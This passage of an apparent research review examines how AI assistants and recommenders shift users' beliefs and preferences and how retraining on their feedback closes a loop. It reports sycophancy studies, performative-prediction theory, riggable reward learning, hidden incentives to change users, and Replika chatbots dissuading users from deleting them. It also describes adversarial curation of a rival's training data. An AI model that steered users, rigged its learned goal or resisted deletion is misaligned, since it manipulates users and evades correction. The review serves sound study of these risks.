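This is the closest laboratory version of the full loop, but the researchers never retrained the network on data from the people it had influenced. The study also concerns perception and stereotypes, such as seeing sadness in more faces, rather than what people want.

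### How people judge their own conduct

Advice about a quarrel touches more directly on what people care about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested flattering advice in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

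After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on how they judged themselves.

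Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to return. Sharma and colleagues had found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude, but could not know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues assigned the answers at random, so their experiments show that the flattery itself raised the ratings. A company that trained a model on such ratings would teach it to make people surer that they were right.

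In the formula above, flattery lowered p, the person's estimate that they were in the wrong. It may also have lowered b, since the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, but the experiments did not separate the two effects. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The experiments mainly measured intentions, so nobody knows how many people failed to apologize as a result.

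### Whom people want to confide in

A preference for talking to AI directly affects the loop by changing who supplies the data and how much. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

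The group sizes imply that about 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI to begin with, so that preference hardly rose. In the group that talked to a stranger, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected and became more willing to talk to one again. People who confide only in AI may never have the experience that would change their minds about other people, which is a different concern from the one in the paper's title.

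Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a longer study, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study can compare kinds of conversation but can't show what would have happened without any. Choosing a new confidant is a real change in preference, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people value friendship less, since they may only have changed their minds about who listens well.

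### Moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to values, which is also one of the smallest. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above five, and for strictness if it was below five.

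On average, ratings of acts people had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and ratings of acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which the team takes as a sign that they did not notice the influence. They might have been influenced even if they had noticed. Teng and colleagues point out that in the second study of writing assistants, attitudes shifted even among people warned of the bias.

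Regression to the mean could also explain the result. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, so the same person's next rating tends to be lower, and an unusually low rating tends to be followed by a higher one. This would move ratings in the same directions as the chatbot's arguments. The neutral condition may not reveal the effect, because the falling and rising ratings could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A larger experiment that randomized which way the chatbot argued would be more convincing.

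Even if the effect is real, calling it a change in "moral values" may overstate it. Someone can judge one manager less harshly while still caring about fairness as much as before. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how severely people thought the wrongdoer should be punished, although it was not meant to change that.

Knowing that a system is learning from them can also change people's moral behavior. *Role Reversals* describes a Washington University experiment in which participants played the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People who thought their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, giving up money because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. The choices recorded from such people show how they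 want an AI to behave, which may differ from how they would otherwise have acted.

### Why a long relationship may differ

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while people may use the same assistant for years. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant's influence may be stronger over such long periods. Socioaffective alignment means making an AI serve a person's goals while accounting for the social and emotional influence each has on the other. Ordinary alignment methods usually treat the person's goals as fixed and their feedback as evidence of those goals. Over a long relationship, an assistant can change both the goals it is meant to serve and how the person perceives its answers.

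According to Kirk and colleagues, people feel that they are in a relationship when each side's behavior affects the other, when neither could easily be replaced, and when past exchanges influence later ones. A chatbot with memory and personalization meets these conditions better than one that forgets every conversation, and emotional closeness makes people more willing to take advice. Kirk and colleagues also warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. They cite Replika, a companion app whose chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting it.

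The theory is plausible, but the evidence so far is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a questionnaire. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Since every group used a chatbot, the changes over time could partly reflect growing familiarity with the task.

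Longer use doesn't always bring people closer to a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which people came to like a chatbot less, and told it less about themselves, over seven conversations in three weeks. That chatbot was far less capable than current ones. The paper also reviews research in which people who spent more time talking to chatbots were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on them. This is a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them.

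### How long the effects last, and what nobody has measured

| Study | What changed | Last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months later | The reduction persisted |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | One month later | 36–42% of the initial shift |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | 14–16 days later | The full shift |
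| Shi and colleagues | Preferred confidant | End of 28 days' use | Unknown after use ends |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion of social media | Same session | Unknown |
| Glickman and Sharot | Judgments of faces | Same session | Unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | Same session | Unknown |

The table implies that about four of the initial ten points from GPT-4o's political conversations remained after a month. No study in it followed people for longer than two months, so none can show whether effects build up over years of use or whether people grow resistant.

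Even a short-lived effect on someone's views can enter the training data. People usually click thumbs-up within minutes of reading an answer, and Cursor can train on users' reactions within hours. If someone uses a system every day, each conversation can renew an effect that would otherwise fade. The data would then reflect their views under constant influence, even if they would return to their earlier views after a month's break.

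Several links in the loop remain unmeasured. Researchers have seldom tested whether a system trained only on user signals changes people's values as a by-product. The feed experiments come closest, but they mainly measured political attitudes. None of the experiments covered here separated values from beliefs, for example by fixing the facts of a case and asking people what they would give up for fairness or friendship. None followed a change in people through to the next version of a model. The 28-day study had data that could have been a start, since OpenAI gave the researchers conversations from people whose preferences had shifted, but they used it to study the people and did not test what a model would learn from those conversations.

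## What repeated retraining converges to

Theory can show, under stated assumptions, where repeating the deployment loop many times leads. The standard framework comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one. Some predictions fulfill themselves, as in the earlier bank loan example, while others defeat themselves. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers take that road and it fills up.

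### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce once model θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whatever the model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a piece of data z. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

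The company releases model θ_t, collects the data people produce while using it, and switches to the model that would have done best on those data. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

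The formulas differ only in the data used to evaluate the models. Retraining compares all models on the data from the last release, while finding the optimal model means evaluating each one on the data its own release would produce.

Suppose a news app chooses how prominently to show sports, θ, where 0 means not at all. Readers' average interest in sports is 10 + 0.25θ, so it grows slightly as they see more. The app's loss is θ²/2 − θz, where z is a reader's interest. For any fixed set of data, this loss is lowest when θ equals the average interest, so each retraining sets θ to the average just observed. Starting from zero, θ becomes 10, then 12.5, then 13.125, and settles at 13.33, where the average interest is also 13.33.

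Now let the readers respond to each choice of θ. The average loss becomes

$$\frac{\theta^2}{2}-\theta(10+0.25\,\theta)=0.25\,\theta^2-10\,\theta$$

This is lowest at θ = 20, where it is −100, compared with −88.9 at the stable point. So the app has settled on a model that is not the best even by its own measure. θ would not stay at 20 if someone set it there. Readers' interest would then be 15, so the next retraining would reduce θ to 15, and later ones would bring it back to 13.33.

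The gap arises because the loss can be written as two terms, ½(θ − z)² − z²/2. The first penalizes a mismatch between the app and its readers. The second lowers the loss as readers become more interested in sports, but retraining ignores this effect because it treats the data as fixed. With only the first term, 13.33 would be optimal as well as stable. The optimum of 20 is therefore best by the app's measure, but readers are not necessarily better off there.

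### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how strongly the data favour one best model. (This β is unrelated to the earlier one, which measured how hard training pushes towards a reward.) The condition requires people's reactions to a change in the model to be weak compared with how strongly the data favour one best model. When it holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

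In the news app β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance falls to a quarter with each retraining, from 13.33 to 3.33 to 0.83. If interest were 10 + 1.1θ, θ would go from 0 to 10, 21 and 33.1 and keep growing. Abrupt reactions can also prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which an event happens exactly when the model gives it a probability below one half, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app would alternate in a similar way if it kept sending everyone to whichever road was empty last time.

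They also simulated a bank that retrains its credit model while applicants adjust things such as their number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but never settled when they reacted strongly. The applicants' reactions followed an assumed formula, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how strongly real applicants react.

Convergence is also poor evidence of a good result. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together under some further conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be uninformative. With the same loss and an average interest of 0.75θ, retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time and converges to zero. But the loss after readers respond is −0.25θ², so zero is the worst possible choice.

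A company could not easily tell if a stable model was suboptimal. It can check stability just by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether the model changes. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, to check that the model is optimal, the company would have to know how well every other possible model would do on the data its own deployment would produce. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since all the data it receives are consistent with it.

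The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. The experiment on X's feed contradicts this assumption, because the algorithm's influence continued after it was removed. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that change gradually. Retraining also converges in some of these versions, but only if people's reactions stay within a limit specific to each version.

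### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways to lower the loss. A system can learn, which means fitting people as they are now, or it can steer them towards behavior that suits its measure better. If φ is the current model, the loss of a new model θ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{fit to current data}}+\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{effect of moving the data}}$$

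Suppose the news app moves θ from 13.33 to 20. On current data, its risk, or average loss, worsens from −88.9 to −66.7. Readers then become more interested in sports, which improves the loss by 33.3, to −100. Plain retraining would never make this move because it minimizes loss only on current data. A team that tried θ = 20 in an A/B test could find the gain, provided the test lasted long enough for readers to change. The next section covers systems that gain by changing their users in this way.

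How much a platform can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and other colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power* (2022):

$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\big]$$

F is the set of changes the platform could make, and U is the set of users. z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do after change f, and "dist" is the investigator's chosen measure of the difference between the two. Performative power is the average difference across users under the change in F that makes this average largest. Nobody can test every change, but the measured average effect of any single change gives a lower bound on performative power.

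A study of search advertising found that showing an ad in the top position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second position's average of about 0.0233. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report online experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower diverted as much as 66% of its traffic. They combine this figure with assumptions about how many visitors a comparison-shopping site gets through Google, and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The estimate depends on those assumptions, but the calculation shows why a regulator would need to know both the effect on each search and the share of visits that begin with a search.

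In simple economic models, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalization increases it, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. Chatbots are probably not interchangeable to the people most attached to them, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. Measured performative power also depends on which outcome the investigator records. A platform that can redirect a fifth of people's clicks can change what they see, but this is a weaker power than being able to change what they want.

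### Narrowing in recommenders

A recommender's own ranking can distort the click data it learns from. If position affected two equally appealing videos as it affected the ads, the top video would get clicks 2.8% of the time and the one below it 2.3%. A recommender that ranks by raw click rate would treat the top video as better and leave it there. It would do the same if the videos started in the opposite order, so both rankings are stable and the starting order determines which one persists, without any change in viewers' tastes.

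*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates recommenders that learn from choices influenced by earlier recommendations. The simulated users' choices became more alike without the users getting more out of them. The users' tastes were fixed, so the narrowing came from what the system offered and how it interpreted the results.

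In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) made the opposite assumption, that a person's interest in an item changes with exposure to it. Interests can then drift to extremes, and a system that predicts them accurately can speed this up. Showing some items at random or continually adding new ones slows the drift.

Some recommenders now use language models to write user profiles, fill gaps in the data or choose which items to recommend, which gives errors another way to enter the loop. In simulated loops on standard datasets, these components can give popular items a further advantage, and details the language model invented about a person or product can end up in later training data.

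The results of these simulations depend heavily on their assumptions. Narrowing is likely when a system treats clicks as pure evidence of taste, seldom shows anything it isn't already confident about, and draws on a fixed set of items. If exposure also strengthens interest, people's tastes narrow along with their choices. Narrowing in what people are shown is realistic, since Kuaishou's recommender OneRec-V2 sharply reduced views of new and little-seen videos. Whether exposure strengthens interest has to be tested with real people rather than in simulation, because repeated exposure can also bore them.

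### Retraining on outputs that users select

Generative models can learn from users' choices without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users typically enlarge one. Enlarged pictures went into JourneyDB, a public dataset that developers can use to train other models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model repeatedly trains on outputs selected this way.

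A small case shows the mechanism. A model makes bright and dark pictures in equal numbers and shows users two at a time. When a pair contains one of each, users choose the bright one 60% of the time. If p is the share of bright pictures, the share among the chosen pictures, and so in the next model's output, is

$$p_{t+1}=p_t^2+2p_t(1-p_t)\times 0.6$$

The first term covers pairs in which both pictures are bright. The middle column below shows the result when the model trains only on chosen pictures. In the last column, half of each round's training data comes from the original, evenly divided collection.

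| Round | Bright, chosen pictures only | Bright, half original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 55% |

Dark pictures almost disappear, although users chose them in 40% of the mixed pairs. The calculation is the same whether each person mildly prefers bright pictures or 40% of people always want dark ones. In the second case, the model ends up giving those 40% almost nothing they like.

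Ferbach and colleagues prove the general result. They assume that users pick an output x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r is an implicit reward that nobody has to write down or measure. When a model is trained only on the selected outputs, the average of e^{r(x)} rises each round by an amount that depends on how much the outputs differ in reward. It stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same, highest reward. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of this training have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = t in the formula for sycophancy given earlier. A company could therefore unintentionally train a model towards users' approval by collecting popular outputs as training data.

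The team tested this with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used a program in place of the users. When the program favored airplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In another run, the program favored any picture that an image classifier could label with confidence, whatever its class. The classes still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some of them. When two thirds of the training data in each round were real images, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

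Adding such data works because it keeps pulling the model back towards a reference. The proof doesn't require the reference to be new, or even real, so outputs of the original model would also work. A company that reuses an old collection preserves both its variety and its gaps. New material from the web may not help much either if it already consists largely of outputs that users have selected.

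### Hostile, mixed and changing selection

Real selections are noisier than this, and some may be hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. The rival's model is still guaranteed to come to fit genuine users if the hostile choices are positively correlated with genuine preferences, but not if the correlation is negative. In CIFAR-10 experiments, they reversed 20% of the preference labels. The model kept producing a reasonable share of the most popular classes when they picked those labels at random, though results varied between runs, but it mostly produced the classes users liked least when an algorithm picked the most damaging labels to reverse.

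Adding real images moved the output towards the mix of classes in the real data, but not towards what users wanted. Reference data can therefore protect variety without correcting a corrupted signal. Wei and Zhang note that filtering out unusual choices may remove the genuine preferences of minorities.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite work by Zhao and colleagues on users whose preferences differ but don't change, where reference data also made the process converge. In Wei and Xie's own model, users' tastes move part of the way towards the generative model's current output after each round. Without reference data, any single kind of output can take over completely if it starts with enough of an advantage, and users' tastes then match it. With enough reference data, the process reaches the same end point wherever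 it starts.

The proof requires more than 83% of the training data to be reference data even when users barely prefer one output to another, and the requirement rises steeply as their preferences get stronger. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, selected outputs could make up only about one part in ten billion of the training data. Yet in those experiments, the classes stayed close to equal over 20 rounds with 90% reference data. The proof's threshold is therefore much too high to use as an estimate of how much reference data a company needs.

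Without reference data, a model whose simulated users initially preferred airplanes went from about 10% airplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one whose users preferred cats shifted similarly towards cats. Selection alone explains most of this collapse, because the users had wanted airplanes or cats from the start and their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Selection also explains the collapse that Ferbach and colleagues found, since their users' tastes never changed. The main effect of changing tastes is that users no longer miss what has disappeared, which matters for lock-in across whole societies.

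The choice of reference data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four threatened classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A reference set divided equally among all ten classes missed this target when it made up half the training data, while a set designed to favor the threatened classes met it with only a third. But the designer has to specify in advance which kinds of output to protect and how much of each to keep, so the method doesn't protect a minority taste that nobody listed.

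## Learning a goal that the system can influence

Plain retraining fits a model to people as they are now and doesn't optimize for changing them. A system that plans several interactions ahead can optimize for such changes. If it also learns its goal from the people it acts on, it can raise its score by giving them what they want or by leading them to want something easier to provide, because the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

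### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximize it. Standard RLHF separates these stages because developers finish the reward model before they train against it. Deployment joins the stages again when developers train the next reward model on feedback from people who have used the current system.

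Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function that yields 10, because a banker's goals are easy to reach. If the answer is "doctor", the child adopts one that yields 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximizes expected reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and has in effect chosen a goal by choosing whom to ask.

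Let h be everything the agent does and observes, π its policy, and P(R | h) the probability that reward function R is the right one after h. A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy, from any point in the process onwards. Otherwise it is riggable, as in the child's case, where asking the mother always produces one goal and asking the father always produces the other.

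Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. The right goal has to depend only on a fact about the world, μ, which the agent can discover but not change:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

If the parents always agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one, asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is instead equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, asking either one gives a 50% chance of "banker". The child then can't shift the expected goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But whenever the parents disagree, the goal still depends on whom the child asked.

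An unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, but the program can expect more reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

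Riggable agents can also act against every goal they might have. Suppose asking the mother takes one point off the child's score, whatever the child's goal turns out to be. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But a child who simply wanted to be a banker, or simply wanted to be a doctor, would do better by not losing that point.

In another version, a program moves around a small grid and loses 0.1 points per step. Both parents would tell it to be a doctor, but it learns not to ask either of them. Without an answer, its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers, so it goes straight for the banker's money and scores 4.9 points by that mixed goal. By the doctor's standard it scores −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A product team behaves similarly when it avoids a survey because it can guess the result.

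Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. For example, an agent could be told to maximize whatever reward people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what people would otherwise have written. In the grid, a program with this kind of goal went directly to the stethoscope. The difficulty is finding out what people would have wanted in a world without the agent.

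The paper concludes that a goal people can revise at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". By definition, the process is riggable unless the expected goal is the same under every policy, including policies that flatter people, tire them out, hide information from them or avoid them altogether. People revise goals in response to what they have seen, and the agent's actions determine part of what they see.

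This result is awkward because people have good reasons to correct a goal after release. Fixing everything in advance would prevent rigging but also preserve the designers' mistakes. A riggable process isn't necessarily dangerous, however. "Riggable" means that some policy could shift the goal, but a particular system may never find that policy or may gain little from it.

A system could influence the goal it learns without deceiving anyone. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question people answered changed the reward function that an algorithm learned from them. One wording led to near-optimal behavior more often than the standard question did, while another helped with larger datasets but not with smaller ones. The researchers chose these wordings to improve learning, but a system that decides when and how to ask for feedback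 could word its questions to make its own goal easier to achieve.

### How a change in training reveals an incentive

A system may benefit from changing people without ever learning to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what keeps such an incentive from affecting a system's behavior. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's behavior causes in its own input data. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can either get better at predicting or make its users more predictable. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crashes it predicts.

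The researchers call an incentive "present" if the behavior would improve performance, and "hidden" if training still doesn't teach that behavior. They built two small tests to show whether an incentive is hidden. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero if its guesses don't affect them. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number every round lowers this to about 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, because the first number no longer adds any error.

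The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, so that an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it to consider only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is the warning sign, because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward for future reward it was supposed to ignore.

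Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still trained on immediate results, but selection favored learners that had happened to improve their own future conditions.

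This can also happen without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with the good rewards that earlier cooperation produced. The algorithm wrongly attributes those rewards to the current action.

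These results matter for the deployment loop because companies also select among versions of a system. A team that keeps whichever version does best in a week-long A/B test selects partly for how that version affected its users during the week, even if each version was trained only on the next click. The experiments behind these results are deliberately tiny, however, so they show that selection can reveal an incentive but not how often it does so in real products.

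Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that people become more interested in any topic they see, and that satisfied users come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, this training increased the drift above 60% accuracy and reduced it below that, so only fairly capable recommenders seem to have exploited the incentive.

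The proposed mitigation, context swapping, moves each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any change the first one makes. This brought the unwanted behavior close to normal levels in both small tests, except in a few settings where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation, the case most like a real product.

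### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to people who change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP is

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

S contains the states of the world, and A contains the system's actions. Θ contains the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ is the person's reward function in state θ. The model does not specify which of these reward functions the system should maximize, so the designer has to decide.

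In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He judges the two actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob once influenced | 100 | −100 |

The real-time objective judges each action by Bob's preferences at that moment:

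$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})$$

The horizon H is the number of steps the system takes into account. If Bob starts in his natural state, showing him conspiracy content at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H. When H = 2, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system does nothing. When H = 3, they are 100 and 30, so the system makes him a conspiracy theorist despite his initial objection. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks and each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

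The initial-preference objective scores every step by θ₀, Bob's state when the developers learned his preferences. If he was in his natural state, conspiracy content scores −100 every time, so the system does nothing. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system earns 100 per step by showing him more. If he then lost interest, the best policy would be to draw him back in, because the objective still counts only his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining might not end it, since Bob would ask for the same content again.

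Using initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone against their later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him to become one, and he would then rate his situation at −10 per step.

Adding the −100 from one version of Bob to the +100 from the other assumes that both use the same scale. If each version could set his own numbers, either could win by exaggerating. This is a problem for anyone who defends the real-time objective by saying that Bob ends up satisfied.

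The story attached to the numbers also affects what seems right. Carroll and colleagues give the same rewards as Bob's to Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people who object to the system's treatment of Bob would probably accept its treatment of Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a view about which changes in a person are legitimate, which philosophers also dispute.

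### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows what each recommends for Bob if he starts in his natural state, and for Derek if he starts out wanting to be a poet. It assumes that the system plans at least three steps ahead unless the objective forbids it.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence | Do nothing |
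| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Do nothing | Do nothing |
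| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer considers right | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Six of the eight objectives can permit undesirable influence. The exceptions are constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, which both tend to favor inaction. Constrained real-time reward does so in all five of the paper's worked examples, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction for a news recommender. It also rules out welcome influence, such as a tutor getting a student interested in mathematics.

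ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is more flexible in principle. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

EU_θ is the total reward expected by the person in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. This protects Bob, but it also gives tired Diana a permanent veto, so the trainer never nudges her. ParetoUD recommends inaction in four of the five examples.

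Standard RLHF resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it and the answer may have influenced them. It also resembles myopic reward, because it usually considers one exchange at a time. Both resemblances are loose. Carroll and colleagues also chose the numbers in their examples, so each failure shows that a notion can go wrong, but not that it often does.

"Doing nothing" is also harder to define outside the model. A feed has to show something, and an assistant that ignores a request has still responded to it. So designers must choose what counts as inaction before they can apply natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD.

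### Shorter horizons

Bob would be safe from the real-time objective if the system planned only two steps ahead. More generally, suppose that influencing someone costs c points at first and gains g points in every later step. It pays when

$$g(H-1)>c$$

For Bob, c is 110 and g is 90, so influence is the better choice once H exceeds about 2.2. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for settings with one irreversible change between two sets of preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal.

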